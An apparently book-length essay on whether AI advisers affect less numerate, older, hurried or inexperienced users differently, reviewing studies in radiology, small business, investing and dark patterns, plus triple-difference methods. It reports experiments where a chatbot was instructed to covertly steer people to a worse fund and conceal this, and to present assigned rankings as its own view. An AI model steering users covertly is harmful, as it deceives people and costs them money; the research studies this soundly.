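Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how convincing this illusion can be. They had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. When they measured unaided error and improvement with AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit clearly more. Each extra point of unaided error went with about a third of a point of extra improvement. When they measured the two on separate sets of X-rays, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

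Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before didn't predict which radiologists benefited either. The AI's accuracy did predict whether it helped. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale, it reduced the radiologists' error by about 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points out, which was rare, it increased their error by about 17 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists have trouble telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

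Other work on medical images disagrees about experience. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained more from AI than specialists did. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because bad luck doesn't affect how long somebody has been a doctor. A review of cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), found larger gains for less experienced readers in several studies, but many of the experience groups in those studies had only one reader. The disagreement may arise because an emergency physician and a fracture specialist differ more in skill than two practising radiologists do.

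More experienced users can also have more room to improve. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a 2025 study of lung cancer scans, compared two radiologists. The one with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI, while the one with 15 years' experience didn't, apparently because the less experienced reader was already more accurate. Two people prove very little, but the example suggests that inexperience can be a misleading marker of room to improve. A researcher who sorted these two by years of practice would have found that AI helped the more experienced one, and might have mistakenly attributed the result to a weakness specific to older radiologists.

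### When novices lose and nobody gains

So far, less skilled people have mostly gained more from AI than others, or about as much, but in Kenya they lost. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some small-business owners there access to an AI assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then tracked their revenues and profits. Universities and philanthropic funds paid for the study, and nobody stood to earn anything from bad advice.

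In their published results, Otis and colleagues detect no average effect. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing poorly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain this difference, since it tends to make weak performers appear to catch up. The estimates come from splitting the sample, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between the groups.

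The weaker entrepreneurs don't seem to have asked different questions or received different advice. Otis and colleagues trace the difference to which suggestions people chose to carry out. The averaging formula leaves out the skill of choosing among suggestions, because it assumes the adviser offers a single number. When a shop owner asks an assistant about an open-ended problem, it can respond with several ideas that are sensible for some shops and ruinous for others, and she has to work out which ones suit hers. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments on AI at work, where the gains depend partly on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the system's output.

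Less skilled workers can follow AI advice more safely in customer support than in running a shop. The assistant at the software company suggested replies to individual customers' problems and could draw on many earlier conversations about similar ones. A less skilled agent who used a suggestion was often borrowing a better agent's answer. A struggling shopkeeper who asks how to increase her profits has no equally close match to borrow from, and if she picks the wrong idea, she bears the loss herself.

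Financial advice could resemble either case. Suppose the bank's assistant gives every customer the same three suggestions: pay off expensive debt, keep some cash for emergencies, and buy Fund X. A numerate customer with a credit card balance sees that the debt comes first, because the card charges more than the fund is likely to earn. A less numerate customer with the same balance buys the fund because it sounds most like investing. She loses money because of a cognitive limit and the bank collects a fee, even though the assistant gave both customers the same honest list.

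## What happens in experiments where the advice is known to be good or bad?

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a chatbot to compare good advice with bad, much as Mrkva and colleagues had compared good and bad defaults. Participants chose between two funds, one of which was certain to pay more, and the chatbot promoted one of the two at random. Because the researchers knew the right choice for every participant, they could measure how much the advice changed people's choices and whether the change benefited them.

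### Two fees and one right answer

Participants set up a savings plan that ran for six periods. In each period they received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence in real money at the end. They first decided how many of the 100 units to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. Only then did they see the exact fees of the two providers that offered the fund. Both providers tracked the same made-up index, so nothing but the fees distinguished them:

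- Provider A took 2 units out of every payment and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units out of every payment and 3% of the final value.

Suppose a participant invests 45 units per period. With Provider A, 43 units reach the fund each time and she keeps 91% of what they grow into, which is worth the same as 39.1 units with no further fee. With Provider B, 39 units reach the fund and she keeps 97%, which comes to 37.8. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so A pays her more whether the market soars or crashes. For someone who invests 100 units the figures are 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B always pays more. In general, if $x$ is the amount invested per period, A is better when

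$(x - 2) \times 0.91 > (x - 6) \times 0.97$

which holds for any $x$ below about 66.7. Anyone who invested up to 66 units should have chosen A, and anyone who invested 67 or more should have chosen B. The other provider was a dominated option. A nervous saver and a gambler who invested the same amount should therefore have made the same choice, even though the two fees look like a trade-off that might depend on taste.

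The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had both fee schedules and the amount each participant was investing, and was instructed to steer the participant subtly towards a randomly chosen provider and never admit to doing so. The instructions supplied no arguments, so the chatbot had to find its own, much like the agents with hidden objectives in the experiments by Sabour and colleagues. This wasn't difficult, since it could truthfully point to A's lower commission or B's lower management fee.

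The chatbot could also identify the better provider. When Greubel and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts and a neutral request to pick the best provider, it was right 99% of the time. So when it recommended the dominated provider, it was following its instructions, and honest error is not a plausible explanation.

About 300 participants chose without advice, and 64% of them picked the better provider. Another 600 talked to the chatbot. Of these, 87% picked the better provider when the chatbot promoted that provider, but only 34% did when it promoted the dominated one.

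A further 600 participants talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers introduced it as the bank's chatbot and said that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider they chose. The bonus was £2.50 if they chose the promoted one. This warning had no detectable effect. With the bank's chatbot, 90% chose correctly after good advice and 35% after bad. Human advisers offered the same bonus were less persuasive, at 80% and 49%. A smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot, at 82% and 38%.

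When the bank's chatbot promotes the dominated provider, it fits the three-part definition of exploitation about as closely as an experiment is likely to. Many people can't easily compare the two fees, the bank earns a bonus, and the customer is certain to receive less. In the neutral version, the same bad advice still harmed customers who followed it, but nobody earned anything from it.

### The same gap with opposite verdicts

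Greubel and colleagues also report results separately for the 897 participants for whom A was right and the 1,203 for whom B was right. The right provider depended only on the amount invested, so the first group can be called small investors (up to 66 units) and the second large investors (67 or more). The small investors tended to score lower on financial literacy, rate their own mathematical ability lower and be more averse to risk. Without advice, only 28.1% of them chose correctly, compared with 87.7% of the large investors. By these measures, the small investors were the more vulnerable group.

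With the neutral chatbot, 74.4% of small investors chose correctly after good advice and 15.8% after bad advice. For large investors, the figures were 95.0% and 48.4%. Greubel and colleagues conclude that people who struggle with the choice benefit substantially from unbiased advice, and that people who choose well on their own are still susceptible to biased advice.

To get an effect gap out of these numbers one has to count movement towards the promoted provider instead of correct answers. Greubel and colleagues don't present their results this way, but it takes only subtraction. When the neutral chatbot promoted A, the share of small investors choosing A rose from 28.1% to 74.4%, a shift of 46 points. Among large investors, for whom A was the wrong choice, it rose from 12.3% to 51.6%, a shift of 39 points. The same subtraction gives the rest of this table:

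| Advisor | Promoted provider | Shift among small investors | Shift among large investors | Who gained by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | A | 46 points | 39 points | Small investors |
| Neutral chatbot | B | 12 points | 7 points | Large investors |
| Bank's chatbot | A | 58 points | 40 points | Small investors |
| Bank's chatbot | B | 9 points | 6 points | Large investors |
| Human lay adviser | A | 38 points | 17 points | Small investors |
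| Human lay adviser | B | 5 points | 4 points | Large investors |

The small investors moved further in every row. This helped them and harmed the large investors who moved when the advisor promoted A, and had the opposite effects when it promoted B.

When the bank's chatbot promoted A, the least knowledgeable customers benefited, and the people it harmed were mostly customers who would have chosen well by themselves. But an investigator who saw only this case would find a bonus that depends on the sale, a hidden instruction to make the sale, and an effect gap of 18 points. She would have good reason to suspect the bank of exploiting its least knowledgeable customers. If the random draw had gone the other way and the bank had promoted B, her suspicion would have been correct, but the gap would have been only about 3 or 4 points.

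Chance could account for some of these gaps. Judging from the published percentages, roughly 120 small investors and 180 large ones chose without advice, and the numbers were broadly similar for each kind of advice. Each gap therefore has a margin of error of about 12 to 14 points. The neutral chatbot's gaps of 7 and 5 points are well within that margin, and so are all the gaps for Provider B. Only the two largest gaps exceed it, 18 points for the bank's chatbot and 21 for the human advisers, both when promoting A. The six rows also aren't independent, because they all use the same no-advice group for comparison.

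### Were the small investors more suggestible?

The shifts also depend on how many people an advisor could still persuade. Without advice, 72% of small investors and 88% of large ones chose Provider B, so a chatbot that promoted B could persuade at most the remaining 28% of small investors and 12% of large ones.

Among people who would otherwise have chosen the other provider, the neutral chatbot persuaded similar shares of small and large investors. When it promoted the right provider, it persuaded about 64% of these small investors and 59% of the large ones. When it promoted the wrong one, it persuaded 44% and 45%. These figures assume that it didn't drive anyone away from the provider it was promoting. The close match is partly luck, since the bank's chatbot persuaded 80% of the small investors and 46% of the large ones when it promoted the right provider, and 33% and 45% when it promoted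 the wrong one.

Judging by the neutral chatbot's results, at least, the small investors weren't especially gullible. Its advice was more persuasive when it was right, and they had more mistakes to correct. Perhaps some participants checked the sums or sensed that an argument was weak. Participants were also slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it had promoted the wrong provider, rating it 3.75 out of 5 instead of 4.08. The difference is small given that the bad advice was certain to leave them with less money, and many who received it were presumably quite content.

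The difference between 28.1% and 87.7% correct is also easy to overinterpret, because both groups mostly chose B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many participants simply looked for the lower management fee, a familiar rule for picking funds. That rule is right for large investors but wrong for small ones. The traits the researchers measured, including financial literacy and mathematical ability, don't account for most of the difference in accuracy. Together they also explain only about 9% of the variation in who became a small investor.

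This arises because the researchers randomised which provider was promoted but let participants choose how much to invest. That amount is related to both a person's traits and which provider is right for her. A cleaner test would give people with high and low literacy the same amount to invest and promote each provider to half of them.

Participants' answers to four financial literacy questions give more direct evidence. Among participants who heard the chatbot promote the dominated provider, each additional correct answer was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing well anyway. Among those who heard it promote the better provider, literacy made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier example of the expert who notices a slant and stops listening. It would also make a wide gap between vulnerable users and others some evidence of bad advice after all.

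The evidence for this is weak, though. The analysis covers only people who received advice, so the more literate ones may have done better because they choose better with or without a chatbot. Nearly nine in ten participants followed the good advice, which left little room for literacy to matter. The difference between the two estimates is also barely outside the margin of error.

There are also reasons to doubt that real savers would react the same way. Participants answered 3.5 of the 4 literacy questions correctly on average and had a median age of 29, so few had the usual markers of vulnerability. The researchers also excluded anyone who got a comprehension question wrong twice. This keeps people who misunderstood the task out of the results, but a bank would find confused customers the easiest to exploit.

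The stakes were also tiny. With average returns, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence, and someone who invested 45 about 4 pence. At 66 units the two providers paid almost exactly the same, but choosing B still counted as a mistake. People might check a recommendation more carefully when their pension depends on it, though pension advice might also be harder to check.

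### When no answer is right

For most of the choices in question here, nobody can produce a formula like the one for the two providers. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, set out to study advice about options with no best answer. They took real market data for three pharmaceutical companies, removed the names, and described each company with an argument for investing and one against. They then asked 240 Americans who had bought shares before to rank the three as long-term investments. The rankings included all six possible orders.

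Each participant then discussed the companies with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, and ranked them again. The chatbot presented a ranking as its own judgement, but the software had assigned it one of the six orders in rotation before the conversation, regardless of what the participant thought. Nobody stood to gain from any particular order, and the evidence didn't single one out, so the researchers couldn't establish that moving towards the chatbot's ranking left a participant better or worse off.

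Less experienced participants seem to have moved further toward the chatbot's ranking. Rahman and colleagues measured how many places closer each person's ranking came to the chatbot's, up to a maximum of 4. The 152 participants who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors moved 1.40 places on average, and the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert moved 0.96. In the less experienced group, 52% changed their ranking at all, compared with 39% in the more experienced group.

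The chatbot probably caused the movement towards its ranking in both groups, even though the experiment had no group without a chatbot. Some people revise a ranking whenever someone asks them twice, but random changes wouldn't, on average, bring them closer to an order that the software had assigned in rotation.

It is less certain that the chatbot moved the less experienced group further. The comparison was exploratory, it relied on people's own descriptions of their experience, and the differences in movement were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Three other differences remained significant after the correction. Less experienced participants felt more influenced by the chatbot (5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but they rated its ethics and sincerity lower. Their confidence in their ranking also rose by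 9 points out of 100, compared with 4 for the others, although their new ranking was no better supported than their original one.

They trusted the chatbot's ethics less than the experienced investors did and rated its reliability and competence about the same, so a higher opinion of the chatbot doesn't explain why they did this. In terms of the averaging formula, they seem to have put less weight on their own judgement rather than more on the advice.

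Rahman and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test personalisation. For half of the participants, the chatbot tied every argument to a fact about their life, such as their job, their income or whether they lived alone. In both groups it used the same information about the companies and defended its assigned order equally consistently. With personalisation, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. Participants in the personalised group noticed that they had been influenced more, but they didn't rate the advice as more correct or the chatbot as more trustworthy.

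Some of the extra influence from personalisation may be legitimate. A person's age has some bearing on whether she should prefer slow growth or quick returns. Her occupation has much less bearing on which drug company should rank first, and on an autonomy theory like Brenncke's, we should be suspicious of a chatbot that gains influence by mentioning it. Personalisation was a questionable technique that made the chatbot more influential, but the researchers found no reliable sign that it worked better on inexperienced people than on experienced ones. With only 44 experienced participants on each side of that comparison, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

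### When the method is known to be manipulative

Greubel and colleagues knew whether the advice was good. Other researchers study *dark patterns*, which are website or app designs that steer people by misleading, shaming or obstructing them, so they know the method of persuasion is a trick. Dark patterns aren't AI advice, but researchers can use them to check the other half of the suspicious investigator's reasoning. If exploiting cognitive limits reliably produces larger effects on less educated or older people, these designs should affect those groups more.

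*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found mostly even effects across more and less vulnerable people. The researchers recruited 2,500 people in Britain to review the website of BeanStocks, an investment service they had invented. A pop-up then offered participants the product for at least £10. One group saw a plain offer with a green button to proceed to payment and a red button to reject. The others saw one of several altered versions. In a "false hierarchy", the reject button was a faint, easily overlooked grey. "Confirm shaming" used wording meant to make people feel bad about refusing, and a "roach motel" made the offer much easier to accept than to decline. People who accepted went on to a payment page, where they could pick an amount or cancel. The researchers revealed the deception before anyone entered full card details.

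Taken together, the dark patterns raised acceptance both at the first click and at the payment page, and the false hierarchy was the most effective. A grey button is not a reason to invest, so this influence bypassed people's judgement. Yet Zac and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in its effect by income or education. Older participants were slightly more susceptible to the false hierarchy and to shaming, and slightly less to the roach motel. The researchers suggest that the roach motel relies on impatience, and older people in their sample were more patient. The estimates for different ages had wide margins of error.

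Financial literacy did not clearly protect people from the dark patterns. In some analyses, the patterns had a slightly larger effect on financially literate people at the payment page, perhaps because they were more interested in an investment product to begin with. A bank that found this gap would be unlikely to call its financially literate customers vulnerable.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), by contrast, tested dark patterns with a fictitious identity-theft protection service and found that they worked better on less educated people. Participants in the two studies faced quite different decisions, so the findings may not contradict each other.

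As Zac and colleagues describe the earlier experiment, participants were told that they had already been signed up for the service. Unless they opted out, it would be free for six months, and then a monthly bill would arrive at an address the website claimed to have worked out from their internet connection and zip code. Someone who misread the page or gave up halfway through therefore became a customer. On the BeanStocks site, someone who got confused bought nothing, because buying required accepting the offer and then choosing an amount. If less educated people are more likely to misunderstand a confusing page, an opt-out design is more likely than an opt-in design to turn that misunderstanding into a sale.

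Zac and colleagues put more emphasis on money. Participants in the earlier experiment hardly responded to the price of the service, which suggests to them that many didn't believe they would have to pay. A payment page makes the cost hard to ignore, and on the BeanStocks site the roach motel and shaming designs lost much of their effect once people reached that page. This is a fair criticism of the earlier study's realism, but it doesn't obviously explain why the studies disagree about education. Doubting the bill was real would make everyone more willing to accept, and it isn't clear why the effect would be larger for people with less schooling.

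The products differed too. Nearly anyone might want protection against identity theft, while an algorithm-driven investment service appeals more to people with some interest in finance. If educated people were more tempted by BeanStocks, a small push would have persuaded many of them, which could have hidden any greater susceptibility among the less educated. A difference between groups is also harder to detect than an average effect, so the British result doesn't prove that the groups responded identically.

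Education may be a poor guide to who has exploitable biases. Zac and colleagues cite survey research by Stango and Zinman (2020), who found that biases varied more among the most educated Americans than between the most and the least educated. A company that exploited one of these biases perfectly would affect many graduates and miss many people who left school early, so a comparison by education would show little difference.

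Luguri and Strahilevitz reported the education difference for mild and moderate dark patterns. If more aggressive designs also work on educated people, the gap shrinks as the manipulation gets worse, and a regulator who investigates only companies with large gaps will miss some of the worst offenders.

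## Do low numeracy, old age, time pressure and inexperience work the same way?

Education was a poor predictor of who would fall for a grey reject button. Low numeracy, old age, time pressure and inexperience may better predict who follows an AI advisor, but they needn't all work in the same direction. In the averaging formula, a user moves further towards advice when she assigns low precision to her own estimate ($p$) or high precision to the advice ($q$). Any of these four markers could change $p$ or $q$, how far from a good choice she starts, or how well she can tell good advice from bad.

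### Numeracy

Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short quiz. One question in the Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely, Galesic and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012), describes a town of 1,000 people. Half of them belong to a choir, including 100 men, and 300 other men don't. The test-taker has to work out the chance that a man picked at random is in the choir. The town has 400 men and 100 of them are in the choir, so the answer is 25%. Someone who answers 20% has divided by the number of choir members instead of the number of men, and could easily make a similar mistake with a fund's fees.

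The less numerate participants in Mrkva and colleagues' experiment stuck with defaults more often, which fits a low $p$. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that more numerate people relied more on advice from an algorithm. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after seeing the advice.

The two results are compatible if numeracy also affects $q$. Numeracy doesn't help people guess a stranger's weight, so $p$ may have been about the same for everyone, while numerate people trusted a calculation more. With fund fees, numeracy would probably raise both $p$ and $q$. A customer who assigns a precision of 1 to her own estimate and 1 to the advice moves halfway toward the advice, and so does a customer who assigns 9 to each. A bank could therefore find no effect gap between them even though only the second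 understands the fees.

An algorithm that supplies a single number also differs from a chatbot that explains its answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a related ability with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost 1.10 dollars, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.) Participants could consult the chatbot, which randomly gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

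In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. The odds of following one fell by about three quarters for each standard deviation (a common unit of spread) increase in score. Similarly, in the two-fund experiment, financial literacy seemed to matter only when the advice was bad. People who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers, but trust and reasoning ability were at most weakly related, so people who reason well can also trust a chatbot too much.

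A low quiz score may also have little to do with ability. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 64% of them were right, compared with 42% of the others. So a bank that sorts customers by an unpaid quiz may partly be sorting them by effort. Savers, however, can't be told right after a pension decision whether it was correct.

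The pension experiment, which involved 400 employees in South Korea, doesn't settle whether low financial knowledge makes people more or less responsive to AI advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* checks whether knowledge predicted how far people moved toward the recommended portfolio, but it doesn't compare the recommendation's effect at different levels of knowledge. People who answered all eleven questions on financial literacy and reasoning correctly moved slightly further toward it than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance. Participants averaged between six and seven correct answers, so comparing perfect scores with all others reveals little about the lowest scorers.

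### Age

Banks know how old their customers are, but age is harder to interpret than a numeracy score. In *The Age of Reason* (2009), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues studied ten kinds of borrowing in the United States and found that middle-aged borrowers generally paid the least in interest and fees, with the low point at around age 53. Their explanation is that the ability to work through an unfamiliar problem declines from early adulthood, while experience builds up, quickly at first and then more slowly.

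One example is a credit card with a low rate on debt transferred from another card and a high rate on new purchases. The best strategy is to transfer the debt and keep using the old card for purchases. Some borrowers did this straight away, some worked it out after a few months and others never did. Middle-aged people were the most likely to do it from the start. However, the study mostly compares people born in different decades, so some of the differences may be due to generation rather than ageing.

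Decline lowers $p$ and experience raises it, so the net effect of age depends on the decision. A 75-year-old woman who ran a business may be better than her grandson at judging a loan, but much worse at judging a type of fund that appeared after she retired. In the pension experiment, participants aged 46 to 55 moved about as far towards the recommendation as those aged 35 to 45. This is weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because the older group was close to the age at which Agarwal and colleagues found the fewest mistakes.

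Older people may also be less familiar with chatbots, which could make them follow advice less, because they distrust the chatbot, or more, because they don't know it can be fluent and wrong. This unfamiliarity should fade as people who have used chatbots for years grow old, though the ability to calculate will presumably still decline with age. So the age gap may be smaller in twenty years even if the assistant stays the same.

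Age also changes which advice is good. A share fund that suits a 40-year-old can be too risky for someone who needs the money in three years. If the assistant recommends Fund X to everyone, an equal shift toward it in both age groups could help the younger customers and hurt the older ones. Low numeracy, by contrast, makes an excessive fee harder to spot but doesn't change whether the fee is excessive.

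### Time pressure

A researcher can test the effect of time pressure by giving each person a time limit on a randomly chosen half of the questions. Everything else about the person stays the same, so any consistent difference in how far he follows advice is an effect of the time limit. She can't make someone temporarily older or less numerate, and although she can train a novice, she can't take the experience away again. For these markers she has to compare different people, who may also differ in things like income and schooling.

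Some researchers treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance on advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this assumption to check a new measure of reliance on AI, expecting people with one hour for a coding task to score higher than people with four. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides direct evidence for the effect. The same 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Their average reliance, calculated from how far they moved towards the AI's answer, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

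*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that following advice more when time is short can be sensible, because accepting a correct recommendation saves time. It would be more worrying if hurried people became worse at noticing bad advice, but the evidence for that is thin. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, hurried participants relied more on a facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium and 31% under low. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

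Shaw and Nave tested time pressure on more people, giving 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of these participants were right, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. Yet they didn't consult the chatbot more often, using it on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% without the limit. When they consulted it, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, against 74.6%. They followed 67.4% of its right answers, against 80.3%, perhaps partly because some of them ran out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

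Without a time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0% of puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71.3% and 12.1%. Time pressure made these people less accurate, but the quality of the advice mattered about as much, since the gap between good and bad advice was about 60 points without the limit and 59 with it.

Consulting a chatbot takes time, so someone with 30 seconds may not bother. Haste might have a different effect in a banking app that already shows the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reviews experiments which suggest that hurried people are more likely to stay with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's recommendation or their own decision. A bank might therefore reverse the effect gap for hurried customers by showing the recommendation after they choose instead of before. But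 participants in the face-matching task gave their own answer first and still relied more on the system when hurried.

Outside the laboratory, a bank would have to guess who is in a hurry, perhaps from how fast they click. But a customer can also click fast because she knows what she wants, or slowly because she is lost. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions and tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. If customers behave similarly, some of the slowest could be among those who rely most on the AI.

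Time pressure is also the easiest of the four for an advisor to create. For example, the bank's assistant can tell customers that an offer ends tonight.

### Inexperience

Researchers may measure inexperience by years in a job, by the number of similar decisions someone has made, or by asking people how skilled they think they are. These measures can give different results.

Years of practice seem to help doctors resist bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80 to 82% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

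Self-rated skill can have a large effect even when the advice is always good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight decisions about matters such as investments, credit cards and debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

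The AI advised one group on every question. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions, which the researchers picked at random. This second group knew that the AI would advise only on some questions. The last two questions were the same for everyone, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest counted as experts. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two questions.

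| Earlier advice | Experts | Non-experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every question | 38.2% | 73.4% | 35.2 points |
| Missing on two questions | 53.3% | 68.1% | 14.8 points |

When every question came with advice, non-experts accepted it 35 percentage points more often than experts did, although none of the advice was bad and nobody earned anything from it. Room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference, because a large gap remained after the researchers accounted for whether each person's first choice was good. Some switches also neither helped nor harmed anyone, since people who had already chosen one good option could only switch to the other.

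When the AI had skipped two earlier questions, the difference between experts and non-experts shrank to 15 points. Most of the change came from experts, who accepted more advice. Non-experts accepted slightly less, but that drop could be due to chance. So a small change in how often the AI gave advice more than halved the difference, without changing whose interests the advice served.

Experts who received advice every time seem to have grown tired of it. On questions they had initially got wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later. Among experts with the selective AI, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental burden of repeatedly comparing recommendations with one's own judgement. Experts reported a lower burden with the selective AI, while non-experts didn't. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden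 accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point rise in experts' acceptance, so something else probably matters more. The gap between novices and experts could widen over months of use simply because experts accept less of the advice.

These people had rated themselves as experts. When the researchers instead measured skill by how often participants' first answers were right, they no longer found that the two groups reacted differently to the missing advice. For the same reason, the gap in the stock-ranking experiment may partly reflect confidence.

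Confidence can be badly misplaced. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% held such a portfolio. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as the others did, but less in the recommended direction. The researchers asked about this belief after participants had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

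In research by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters similarly gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. When experts ignore good advice, it affects novices more, but the novices are the ones behaving sensibly.

### Using age or education in place of a measured limit

A bank knows its customers' ages and perhaps their education, but rarely their scores on a reasoning test. If it uses a demographic group as a stand-in for a cognitive limit, it may misjudge individual customers. Stango and Zinman's survey, *We Are All Behavioral, More, or Less*, found that biases vary widely even among equally educated people.

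Suppose the savings assistant exploits customers who can't compare a yearly fee with a one-off charge. It raises the share choosing Fund X by 40 points among these customers and has no effect on anyone else. If 50% of customers without a degree have this limit and 35% of graduates do, the choice shift is 20 points among the first group and 14 among the second. The effect gap by education is then only 6 points, although the gap by the limit itself is 40. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of the two education groups that have the limit, and education matters in no other way, then

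$\text{gap by education} = (s_1 - s_0) \times \text{gap by limit}$

A regulator who looked only at education could easily dismiss the 6-point difference as noise. Sorting the same customers by whether they could compare the two charges would reveal the 40-point difference.

A large gap between education groups can also count against this explanation. With the same shares, an assistant that persuaded every customer with the limit and nobody else would produce a gap of at most 15 points. If the bank found a gap of 25 points, something else would have to contribute, such as a difference in how much of their savings the two groups already kept in cash.

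## How can group differences be measured after an AI advisor is introduced?

The original figures of 20 and 6 points came from a bank that switched on its savings assistant for a random half of its customers. Companies often launch a product one region at a time instead, and someone then has to estimate what customers there would have done without it. Suppose the bank launches the assistant in its northern branches first and in its southern branches the following year. The table shows the share of customers choosing Fund X in the year before the northern launch and the year after it.

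| Customers | North | South | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numeracy | 20%, then 28% | 20%, then 22% | 6 points |
| High numeracy | 50%, then 62% | 50%, then 52% | 10 points |

Among less numerate customers in the north, the share rose by 8 points. The assistant probably didn't cause all of this, because the share also rose by 2 points in the south, where nobody had the assistant. Perhaps stock prices were climbing everywhere. Subtracting the southern change leaves 6 points, and the same subtraction for numerate customers leaves 10. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

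The method assumes *parallel trends*, which here means that without the assistant, the share would have changed by as many points in the north as in the south. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe what would have happened in the north without the assistant. They can check whether the share changed by similar amounts in both regions in earlier years, but that won't reveal anything else that began in the same month as the launch.

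To compare the groups, she subtracts 10 from 6 and gets an effect gap of −4 points, so the assistant seems to have had a smaller effect on less numerate customers than on the others. This method is called a *triple difference* because it compares periods, regions and groups of customers. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) reports that more than one in twenty papers in top economics journals in 2025 used it.

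The estimated gap between the two groups' effects can be correct even when both estimated effects are wrong. It requires only that the difference between the groups would have changed equally in both regions without the assistant, which Caron calls "parallel gaps". Suppose a northern newspaper ran a series on index funds that raised the share choosing Fund X by 3 points in both groups. The assistant's true effects would be 3 and 7 points instead of 6 and 10, but the gap would still be −4. If only numerate customers read the series, the true effects would be 6 and 7, and the gap would be −1.

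Many researchers use the triple difference for another purpose. As *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) explains, they compare people a policy could affect with a placebo group it couldn't, such as people with no chance of having a child when the policy concerns childbirth. Any change in the placebo group must have another cause, so subtracting it leaves the policy's effect on the people it could affect. The bank has no placebo group, because its numerate customers have the assistant too. Anyone who mistook the −4 for the effect on less numerate customers would wrongly conclude that the assistant had made them less likely to choose Fund X.

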